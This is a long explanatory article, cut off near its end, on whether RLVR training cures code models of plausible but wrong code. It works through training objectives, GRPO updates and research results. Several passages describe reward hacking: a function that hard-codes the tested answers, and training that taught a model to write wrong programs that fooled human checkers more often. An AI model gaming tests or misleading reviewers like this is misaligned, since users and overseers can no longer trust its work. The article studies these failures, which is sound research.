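# Does reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards cure language models of plausible but wrong code?

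## What "plausible code" means and how code models are trained

Language models that write code are neural networks that produce a program one small piece of text at a time. Developers first pre-train a model to predict how a very large body of text and public source code continues, then adjust it in later stages. One of these stages, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), has grown quickly since late 2024. In RLVR, the model attempts tasks and an automatic check, often a set of tests, scores the attempts. Pre-training favours code that resembles existing code, whether or not it works, while RLVR favours code that passes a check. People disagree about how much of the earlier tendency remains after RLVR, and the dispute reached a wide audience in March 2026, when a language model's rewrite of the SQLite database made the phrase "plausible code" popular.

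Take a small case. An online shop wants to show the average rating of each product, and a model offers this function:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    """Return the average of a product's ratings."""
    total = sum(ratings)
    return total / len(ratings)
```

The function reads well, and it passes three tests: a single rating of 5 gives 5, the ratings 1, 2 and 3 give 2, and the ratings 4 and 5 give 4.5. But if nobody has rated a product yet, the list is empty, so the function divides by zero and Python stops with an error. New products weren't in the request, but every shop has them, so the function is wrong. Correct code meets the task's requirements on every valid input, including unwritten requirements that are clear from context.

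This function is invented, but the fault is common. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) prints several functions, verbatim from a model's output, that handle the normal case but skip a rule about odd input. One of them splits a sum of money into n shares and, when n is zero, returns an empty list where it should raise an error. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), a coding agent running Claude 4.5 Sonnet patched Sphinx, a documentation generator, but overlooked the empty tuple, so `A[()]` came out as `A[]`, which is not valid Python. People make the same mistakes. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of 164 Python problems with hand-written solutions. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) ran those solutions against a much larger set of tests, and 21 of them failed (five on problems whose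 wording was ambiguous). Models learn first from public code, which presumably has similar gaps.

Whether a crash on an empty list counts as an error can be unclear without knowing how the function will be used. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a task from MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, where a generated test required the answer 0 for an empty list. Of 80 distinct programs from code-davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, 61 crashed on that test, 11 gave another wrong result and 8 passed. The reference solution crashes too, because its author assumed, without saying so, that the list would not be empty.

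### Three senses of "plausible"

People call code plausible in three senses, and often switch between them when arguing about RLVR. The pretrained model may give the code a high probability, the code may convince a reader, or it may pass the available tests. `average_rating` is probably plausible in all three senses, since dividing a sum by a length is about the most familiar way to write an average, but small edits can make it plausible in some senses and not others.

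Changing `/` to `//`, Python's division that rounds down, leaves the code looking familiar, and a hurried reviewer might well approve it, but it returns 4 for the ratings 4 and 5 and so fails the third test. Adding a line that returns `None` when `ratings` is `None`, under the comment "no ratings yet", makes the function look more careful, but it still crashes on the empty list. A third version could contain only the three tested lists and their answers. It passes every test, but no competent reader would accept it, and a pretrained model would seldom produce it unprompted. This is a crude case of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend.

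The senses overlap. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, an early OpenAI code model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. That program passed the tests on 44.5% of the problems, which was better than a program picked at random. But at least one of the 100 programs passed on 77.5% of the problems, so picking by probability often missed a working program that the model had produced.

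### From next-token prediction to human feedback

A model handles text as tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. (Python uses many runs of spaces, so Chen and colleagues gave Codex extra tokens for them, which let it represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.) Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a program, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

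Pre-training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit real text. At each position, the model receives a penalty based on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1 and grows as the probability approaches 0. The average penalty, called cross-entropy, measures how poorly the model fits the text. This procedure never runs a program. If 95 of every 100 comparable functions in the training data leave out the check for an empty list (an invented figure), the model's average penalty is lowest when it leaves out the check about as often in that context.

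The choice of data does not necessarily help either. Codex was trained on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, after a filter had removed files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. These criteria all concern how a file looks. Still, much public code works, so a model that predicts it well will often write code that works. With one attempt per problem, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of HumanEval and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%, and the larger models also predicted code better.

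A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably answer requests. In the introduction to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that instruction tuning addresses this by applying the same next-token loss to carefully prepared questions and answers. The model still learns by imitating examples, but better examples can help with correctness. When Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correctly implemented standalone functions, its score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

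Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on judgements of its own output. People compare responses, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with a high predicted preference. The reward model scores the whole response, whereas cross-entropy scores each token. For code, the target is therefore to convince a reader. A rater will mark `average_rating` down if they spot the missing check and reward it otherwise.

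Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the gap between what is correct and what looks correct. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, their evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, while the share of programs that were correct barely changed. Although the paper's title refers to RLHF, passing two tests is checked automatically, so the programming half of the experiment is close to RLVR. When the researchers rewarded the model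 for passing the full set of tests, the wrong programs that remained misled people far less often.

### One round of RLVR on a coding task

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models. Its method keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer passes its check and zero if it does not. The verifier can be an answer key for mathematics or a proof checker for formal proofs, and for code it is usually a test suite.

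Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the team first planned to use the term "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because problems in areas such as code may have many right answers, so the reward depends on running a check rather than comparing against a single answer. Such a check can miss flaws. Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. His program passes all three tests and earns the full reward, but it recomputes the same values so many times that it would not finish in any useful time for an input of 100.

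In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model on 250 MBPP tasks with about three tests each. The model wrote eight programs for every task. Suppose the task in one round is `average_rating`, with the three tests above. Five of the eight programs divide without checking for an empty list, one includes the check, one rounds down by mistake and one has a syntax error. When the verifier runs the tests, the first six programs pass and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0.

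The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each program with the average of its group. It changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the six passing programs more likely and those of the two failures less likely. The model gets better at the task as tested, since it will round down less often. But five of the six passing programs lack the check, and they earned the same reward as the one that has it, so nothing in this round favours the careful version.

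If a fourth test uses an empty list, only one program passes. Its score is far above the group average, so the update makes the check more likely and the five programs that lack it less likely. This works only because one of the eight programs happened to contain the check. If none had, all eight would have scored 0, and GRPO would have had no difference to learn from.

Training repeats such rounds over the same tasks. Lambert writes that instruction tuning usually makes one or two passes over the data, while RLVR can make hundreds or thousands, and that this turns behaviour that rarely works in the starting model into robust behaviour. The same repetition can also reinforce wrong programs that pass the tests.

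A false positive is a wrong program that the verifier accepts. Zhang stresses that false positives in a fixed test suite differ from random scoring mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it. Finding false positives requires a more reliable check than the verifier. Zhang counts a program as a false positive when it passes the original MBPP tests but fails a set of roughly a hundred extra tests per task. Because the extra tests can also be faulty, he had the flagged programs audited under written rules.

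Lambert's RLHF Book uses "base model" to mean a model straight out of pre-training. In experiments on RLVR, the term usually means the model before reinforcement learning began, which may already have been through other training stages. Zhang's main base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned.

Researchers usually compare a base model with its trained successor using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is accepted, averaged over a set of problems. Chen and colleagues reported that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@1 is close to what a user gets from a single request. With a large k, pass@k is closer to measuring whether the model can produce an accepted program at all, but a user benefits from that only if they have some way to tell which attempt is good.

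Pass@k depends on the tests used to measure it. In the round above, six of eight programs passed the three original tests, which gives an estimated pass@1 of about 75%. Adding a test for the empty list lowers the same model's estimated pass@1 to 12.5%. With that test included, its pass@8 is about 66% if the attempts are independent.

### What it would mean for the tendency to survive

The claim that the pull towards plausible code "survives" RLVR could mean that the same wrong programs remain likely. Researchers can test this by sampling from the base model and the trained model, on the same tasks and with the same settings, and counting how often each model produces each wrong program. Zhang did a version of this, sampling new programs from the base models and looking for the characteristic wrong outputs that the weak tests had rewarded during training. RLVR cannot have created an error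 that was present before it began, although a weak reward may have preserved the error or made it more frequent.

The claim could also mean that accuracy still depends on how probable the right answer is. This can be tested with pairs of tasks that are equally hard but differ in how familiar the correct answer looks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked models to decode a simple cipher whose hidden message was sometimes an ordinary sentence and sometimes an improbable string of words. The decoding rule was the same in both cases, so a gap in accuracy suggests that the probability of the answer matters. Another of their tasks could be adapted to code by asking for one function that multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and another that multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31, which has no standard use. A gap in a finished model shows that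 the dependence remains, but finding out whether RLVR narrowed the gap requires testing the same model on the same pairs before and after RLVR.

Finally, RLVR might add new plausible errors, making code wrong and persuasive in ways the base model's code was not. An experiment can test this by training two copies of one base model on identical tasks and changing only the verifier. Zhang's study does this, basing the reward on the original MBPP tests in one arm and on the extra tests in the other. If a kind of error is absent from the base model's samples, appears under the weak tests and becomes more common as training goes on, but does not appear under the strong tests, the reward probably caused it.

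That argument is weakest where it relies on an error being missing from the samples. Zhang points out that for some tasks only four of the base model's programs had passed the original tests, and finding no false positives among four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. A rare error can also be absent from a few dozen samples and then appear during training, which draws far more, so it looks new even though the base model could already produce it.

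## What the training objectives predict

Pre-training and RLVR each optimise a quantity given by a short formula. Each formula implies which programs an ideally trained model would write, and therefore which errors should survive. Real training never reaches this ideal, but the predictions show what to look for in experiments.

Suppose a base model answers the request for `average_rating` with one of three programs. Program A has probability 0.6 and works on ordinary ratings but doesn't handle an empty list. Program B has probability 0.1 and is the only correct one, since it handles both. Program C has probability 0.3 and fails even on ordinary ratings.

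### Cross-entropy copies the data

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training data, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Cross-entropy is

```
L(q) = − Σ p(x) log q(x)
```

where the sum runs over all texts. (The model works token by token, but the logarithm of a program's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the penalties add up to the same thing.) The formula splits into two parts:

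```
L(q) = − Σ p(x) log p(x)  +  Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]
```

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p, so the ideal pretrained model reproduces its data, including the bugs.

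If 60% of comparable functions in the data are like program A, 10% like B and 30% like C, a model with those probabilities has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.90 (using natural logarithms). If B is the correct program and A is wrong, a model that wrote B 98% of the time, and A and C 1% each, would be far more useful, but its loss would be about 4.15. Both losses would be the same if A were correct and B wrong, so cross-entropy favours correct code only where correct code is also common.

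People often sample code from a model at a low temperature, which exaggerates differences in probability. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the three programs, a temperature of 0.5 gives A 78%, B 2% and C 20%. At 0.2, A has 97% and B about one chance in ten thousand. As T approaches zero, only the most common version remains. In practice the software applies the temperature to each token, and picking the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely program. But A and B diverge at a single token, where B begins an `if` and A starts adding up the ratings, and near zero temperature the software picks A's token there because it is more likely.

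Low temperature removes occasional errors when the most common version of the code is correct, but it makes a bug nearly certain when that version has one.

### Errors that clean data would not remove

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a well-fitted model would still make errors even if its training data contained none. A model that matched correct code exactly would write only correct code, but achieving that match would take an impractical amount of data. They relate the errors a model writes to the errors it would make in the simpler task of telling valid texts from invalid ones.

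They start with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. They then imagine a quiz. Half of its items come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The model's probabilities supply the answers: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. With err for the probability that the model writes an error, and err_quiz for the share of quiz items it gets wrong, the bound is

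```
err  ≥  2 · err_quiz  −  |V| / |E|  −  δ
```

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model and the total probability of the same texts under the data.

In this simple case, the proof starts with the mistakes on the quiz, which are valid texts below the threshold and errors above it. Twice the quiz error therefore equals the data's probability below the threshold plus the fraction of all errors that lie above it. Each error above the threshold has a model probability of more than 1/|E|, so that fraction is no larger than the total probability the model gives to those errors. The data's probability below the threshold is at most the model's probability there plus δ. The model's probability there comes from the remaining errors and some valid texts, which contribute at most |V|/|E| because each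 has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these up gives the bound.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pre-training. If multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy, training has not finished. Their lower bound on the error rate is clearest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

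For code, the nearest equivalent of a birthday is a detail that nobody could infer, such as the name of an option in an obscure library or one company's rule for rounding invoices. The missing check in `average_rating`, by contrast, falls under a general rule about dividing by a length, which a model can learn from many examples. Copying explains this error better, but Kalai and colleagues mention copying only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and don't analyze it formally.

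The bound is also harder to use for code. In the version with prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A single request can have thousands of equivalent correct programs that differ in variable names or line order. If another request has few plausible wrong answers, the right-hand side becomes negative and the bound gives no information. So the theorem is a reason to expect base models to write some wrong code even after training on clean data, but it does not predict how much.

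The bound also does not automatically apply after reinforcement learning, because a model can escape it by becoming badly calibrated, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues state that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Whether RLVR removes them depends on what it rewards.

### RLVR with a penalty for leaving the base model

Many RLVR recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the base model. Write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of a program y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. For a single task, training then tries to maximise

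```
Σ π(y) R(y)  −  β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]
```

The second sum is again a KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the standard method is to add a constant λ for that condition (a Lagrange multiplier) and set the derivative for each program to zero:

```
R(y)  −  β ( log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 )  +  λ  =  0
```

Solving for π(y) gives

```
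π(y)  =  π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z
```

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the solution is the only maximum. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which researchers on language models largely rediscovered.

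Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

```
π(A) / π(B)  =  [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · exp( [ R(A) − R(B) ] / β )
```

If the two programs earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay the same as in the base model. In the example, A starts six times as likely as B, so if the tests accept both, A is still six times as likely after training.

Suppose exp(1/β) is 20, so an accepted program's probability is multiplied by 20 before rescaling. Under weak tests that accept A and B, the three programs have weights of 12, 2 and 0.3, which rescale to probabilities of about 84%, 14% and 2%. Under strong tests that accept only B, the weights are 0.6, 2 and 0.3, and the probabilities are about 21%, 69% and 10%.

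| | A (wrong on the empty list) | B (correct) | C (broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Weak tests, with penalty | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Strong tests, with penalty | 21% | 69% | 10% |

With the weak tests, the pass rate rises from 70% to 98%, but the share of correct programs rises only from 10% to 14%. A also becomes more common, because A and B split the probability removed from C. Weakening the penalty by lowering β never raises B's share above one in seven with the weak tests, whereas with the strong tests it brings B's share close to 100%.

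The base model's probabilities matter even when the tests are perfect. Suppose B had started at 0.001 and A at 0.699. The same twentyfold boost under the strong tests would raise B to only about 2%. A weaker penalty would raise it further, but the ideal solution doesn't show whether training would find B at all.

The conclusion about equal rewards also holds when the two models swap places in the KL penalty, which changes the penalty's value. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best solution for this reversed penalty, in which each strategy's final probability is its base probability times β, divided by a constant minus its reward. Two strategies with equal rewards have the same divisor, so they keep their base odds.

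Actual training may not keep them. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine of the 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The model can see only the second symbol when choosing the third, so it cannot represent the ideal solution. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, whereas the ideal solution would have kept about 49% on the other six accepted sequences. With β at 0.1, training put 97% on a single sequence. A version of the model that could represent the ideal solution also collapsed when β was very small, although starting from a solution with a moderate β reduced the problem.

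In the toy model, the collapse favored the sequences that were easiest to produce. If coding models behave similarly, a simple program might displace a more careful one even when both pass. But a toy model with 27 sequences is far simpler than a language model, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction.

### RLVR without the penalty

Some recent training recipes drop the penalty. Under weak tests, a model that always writes A then gets the same reward as one that always writes B or any mixture of the two, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes.

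The path is easy to calculate if each program has its own adjustable score z. The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes π(y) proportional to exp(z). If J is the mean reward, its derivative with respect to a program's score is

```
∂J / ∂z(y)  =  π(y) · ( R(y) − J )
```

Plain gradient ascent raises each score at this rate. The log-odds of A over B are simply the difference between their scores, so they change at the rate

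```
d/dt  log [ π(A) / π(B) ]  =  π(A) ( R(A) − J )  −  π(B) ( R(B) − J )
```

When both programs earn a reward of 1, the right-hand side becomes (π(A) − π(B)) (1 − J). At the start of the example, this is (0.6 − 0.1)(1 − 0.7), or 0.15. The rate is positive, so training increasingly favors the more likely program, although both earn the same reward.

B's probability falls slightly from the first step, although B passes every test, because A's score rises six times as fast and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Without the penalty, if the calculation runs until 99% of the programs pass, A has about 96% and B about 3%, so the model passes nearly every test but writes correct code less often than before. With the penalty, B rose from 10% to 14%.

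Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of this rate formula. They also trained a model with GRPO in a small grid world with several equally good regions, and it concentrated on one of them. They claim in the abstract that such collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm or regularisation, but their theorem covers only a softmax over whole outcomes, trained by plain gradient ascent on expected reward alone. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the ideal solution then keeps both A and B. A different update rule can also change the result. If each program's score moved by R(y) − J, regardless of how often the program appeared, the odds between A and B would stay the same.

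Under strong tests, training eventually makes the correct program the most likely output, but the base model's probabilities affect how quickly this happens. In the original example, B's log-odds over A initially grow at a rate of 0.15. If B instead starts with probability 0.001 and A with 0.699, the initial rate is about 0.0017, nearly ninety times slower.

### What one GRPO update does

These calculations use exact probabilities, but GRPO sees only a handful of samples. For each program in a group, it computes an "advantage", which determines the direction and strength of the update. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, give the formula:

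```
advantage(i)  =  ( r(i) − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )
```

The earlier round of eight programs amounts to five copies of A, one of B and two of C. Under the weak tests, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each copy of A or B gets an advantage of +0.58 and each copy of C gets −1.73. Under the strong tests, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so B gets +2.65 and each of the other seven programs gets −0.38.

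With the weak tests, five copies of A contribute to the update but only one copy of B does, so A, the more likely program, gains more probability than B in a finite sample too. With the strong tests, dividing by the standard deviation favours B, because a rare success gets a large advantage.

That helps only when B appears in the group. If B has a probability of 0.1, it appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight, but if its probability is 0.001, it appears in fewer than 1%. The advantages are all zero when every program passes or none does, so a group of six As and two Bs, all passing the weak tests, would not change the relative probabilities of A and B.

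GRPO also stops raising the probability of a program with a positive advantage once an update has increased it by a set fraction, say 20%. If A and B both reach that limit, both become 20% more probable and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. He and colleagues therefore argue that GRPO's loss does not inherently favour likely solutions. They did measure such a bias when training a model to write formal proofs, but they attribute it to the optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into changes in the model's parameters. Sinha and colleagues attribute such a bias to the objective. The softmax calculation fits He and colleagues' account better, because the drift towards A disappears under a different update rule. Under either account, B does not gain on A when both pass.

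Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how well training withstands random verifier mistakes. They trained models on MBPP and, with probability p, reversed every test result in a group, which negates each advantage. The average advantage is then (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% noise it keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. The trained model's average score at that noise level was within one percentage point of the score without noise, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a larger loss.

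They drew new noise each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier, such as those in Zhang's weak tests. Their results therefore do not show that weak tests hardly matter, though their title could suggest it.

### Shared parameters and long reasoning

The weakest assumption here is that each task has its own separate probabilities. A real network uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one can change the probabilities for another. Suppose the tests for `average_rating` are weak but a hundred other tasks have tests with empty lists. Training on those tasks could teach the model to check for empty input in general, which would make B more likely relative to A even though the two earn the same reward. If most tasks also lack tests with empty lists, the model may instead learn that such checks are unnecessary.

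There is good evidence that learning carries over between tasks. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. Its average test score rose from 0.487 to 0.884 when the training tests ran without added noise. Part of the gain may come from formatting, since responses without a proper code block lost points and many early responses ran out of space before finishing.

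He and colleagues have cleaner evidence, though from proofs rather than programs. Their model went through 9,600 theorems once, making 32 attempts at each before training on it. It proved 7,860 of them, compared with 7,707 for the same model without this training. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so wrong answers that passed a weak check cannot explain this gain. Neither study measured the kind of transfer B would need, in which a specific habit, such as checking for empty input, spreads from tasks that test it to tasks that do not.

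Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final program, and the probability of the program depends on what the reasoning contains. Suppose a model lists edge cases in 10% of its responses, and writes B in 80% of those responses but only about 2% of the others. B's overall probability is then about 0.1, as in the example. Training on other tasks might make the model list edge cases in 90% of its responses. That would raise B's probability to about 0.72, even if the model's choice of program after each kind of reasoning did not change.

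Reasoning alone does not overturn the result about equal rewards. If the reward depends only on the final program, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every response ending in a given program by the same factor. Adding up those responses therefore gives programs with equal rewards the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, provided that the base model was also allowed to reason. However, reasoning gives the model a way to apply what it learns from well-tested tasks to poorly tested ones.

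Reasoning can change which answer a model is likely to give. Kalai et al. report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told to give only the number. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. R1's training included RLVR, but the comparison is between two finished models that answer in different ways, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reward. He et al. caution that GRPO may behave differently in models that plan, backtrack and criticise their own work.

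### Predictions

The calculations lead to several predictions, the first of which concerns false positives. If the tests accept a common wrong program and a rarer correct one, the wrong program's share of accepted programs should stay about the same or rise during RLVR. Its share of all programs should rise in either case, as fewer programs fail the tests. If the correct program's share of accepted programs rose instead, the cause would have to be something other than the reward for that task, most plausibly training on other tasks. That explanation would be much less likely if the tests for every training task had the same gap.

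Strong tests should reduce the same errors substantially where the base model already writes the correct version fairly often, but only slightly where that version rarely appears in a group of samples. Finished models should therefore still do better when the correct answer is likely than when it is unlikely. This gap should narrow most on the kinds of task that RLVR covered with good tests.

Training should affect pass@k differently at small and large k. A model can pass more often in one attempt by writing its common accepted programs more often, but this adds little to the number of problems it can solve in hundreds of attempts. Pass@k could even decline on tests stricter than the training verifier. In the example, the base model's pass@8 on the strong tests is 57%. Training on the weak tests raises it to about 70% with the penalty and lowers it to about 21% without it.

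The formulas also help explain errors that seem new. With the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the base model's probabilities, and GRPO can reward only programs that the model has written. So if a wrong program becomes common during training, the model must have written it by chance at some point and been rewarded for it, unless rewards on other tasks made it more likely.

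## Tests of finished models on likely and unlikely answers

If pre-training still shapes what a finished model writes, the model should do better on tasks whose right answer is a likely piece of text than on equally hard tasks whose right answer is unlikely. Researchers can test this without access to the training by varying how probable the right answer is and counting the model's errors. The oldest of these studies used models that predate RLVR, and their results give a baseline for later reasoning models.

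### Probability and correctness in Codex

Codex learned only by next-token prediction, and its probabilities held some information about which programs worked. But choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token from a hundred samples recovered only about 7 of the 40 percentage points between taking a single sample and always choosing a working program when the hundred included one. Chen and colleagues also tried ranking samples by total log-probability, which measures how likely the model was to write exactly that program. This could do slightly worse than picking at random, possibly because the total falls with every extra token and so favours short programs.

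They also tested whether Codex writes buggier code when its prompt contains bugs. For 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. One function should list the planets between two given planets. It works when the first planet is nearer the Sun, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus. They then had Codex solve other HumanEval problems with three correct solutions, three buggy solutions or no solutions in the prompt.

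Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it in a comment to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The trend with size is expected from cross-entropy training, since a better predictor is also better at matching the quality of the surrounding code. Chen and colleagues considered whether the model might instead do worse because the input was unusual, but thought this unlikely to matter much because they had chosen bugs of a kind common on GitHub.

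The result also shows that Codex could write better code than it often did. Good examples in the prompt were enough to get the better code, and later training could in principle make it the default.

### Making the right answer unlikely

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, which gives a simple way to make correct code look absurd:

```python
len, print = print, len

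def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

If a Python program starts by swapping the names `len` and `print`, then `print` measures length and `len` prints. The correct body for a function that prints the length of `x` is now `len(print(x))`, and the familiar `print(len(x))` is wrong. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) built 1,000 such cases from functions on GitHub. For each case, they compared the probability a model gave the original body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave the corrected body.

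Every model scored this way, across GPT-3, Codex and three other families, assigned the wrong body a higher probability every time, whereas random guessing would have been right half the time. In two families of general text models, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, this gap was wider for larger models. The code models mostly showed no clear trend with size. Codex improved with size, but the comparison included only two Codex models. The instruction-following versions of GPT-3 did worse than the plain ones.

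A low score on this test is close to guaranteed for any model that predicts real code well, because hardly anyone has ever written the corrected bodies. A low probability also does not show that the model would fail if it could work through the swap first. But chat models also did badly when Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models did so 10% to 18% of the time. GPT-4 also failed to reach the right continuation when given hints over several rounds of conversation.

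*Embers of Autoregression* tests a wider range of tasks, though most are text puzzles. McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a very improbable set by shuffling the words of those sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to recover the sentences from a cipher, from Pig Latin or from reversed word order. In a second group of experiments, the researchers compared common versions of tasks with rare versions that need the same steps.

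| GPT-4's task | Likely answer or common version | Unlikely answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
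| Compute 9/5 x + 32, or 7/5 x + 31 | 33% | 0% |

The first four rows vary the answer and the last three vary the task. Some of the gaps might just reflect difficulty, since sorting backwards could be harder than sorting forwards, so McCoy and colleagues also had the models sort numbers. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending numbers and 80% on descending ones. The effect is even clearer with ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which are both common in explanations of ciphers, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

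The wrong answers were revealing too. When the hidden sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "a bridge of their own". McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

```
P(output | input)  ∝  P(input | output) · P(output)
```

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a candidate sentence, and the second measures how common that sentence is. (They do not claim that a model computes these two numbers separately.) Suppose the correct word is "owl", and a model that knows the cipher poorly gives the message a fit of 0.9 with "owl" and 0.05 with "own". If "own" is a hundred times more common in that position, and we set the commonness of "owl" to 1, the products are 0.9 for "owl" and 5 for "own", so the model favours "own". If the model knew the cipher better and the fit with "own" dropped to 0.001, the products would be 0.9 and 0.1, and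 the model would favour "owl". These invented figures show why the bias towards likely text should weaken as a model masters a task and return when the task gets harder.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that where a model makes errors, it makes more of them on unlikely answers and rare tasks. They do not claim that models cannot do the rare versions. They used plain prompts, and they say that asking a model to work step by step can raise accuracy a good deal.

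How much of this applies to code has to be inferred, and it probably varies with the task. A model that fails to decode a message with a shift of 12 can still write a decoding function that takes the shift as a parameter, and the computer then does the decoding. Likewise, writing a function for 7/5 x + 31 only requires copying two constants. The risk of error is greater when the program text itself has to be unusual, as with the swapped built-ins. McCoy and colleagues also cite parallel work by Wu and colleagues, in which models were worse at working out what Python code does when list indexing starts at 1 instead of 0.

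### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes hidden reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 on reasoning problems but published few details. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the preview on some of their earlier tasks.

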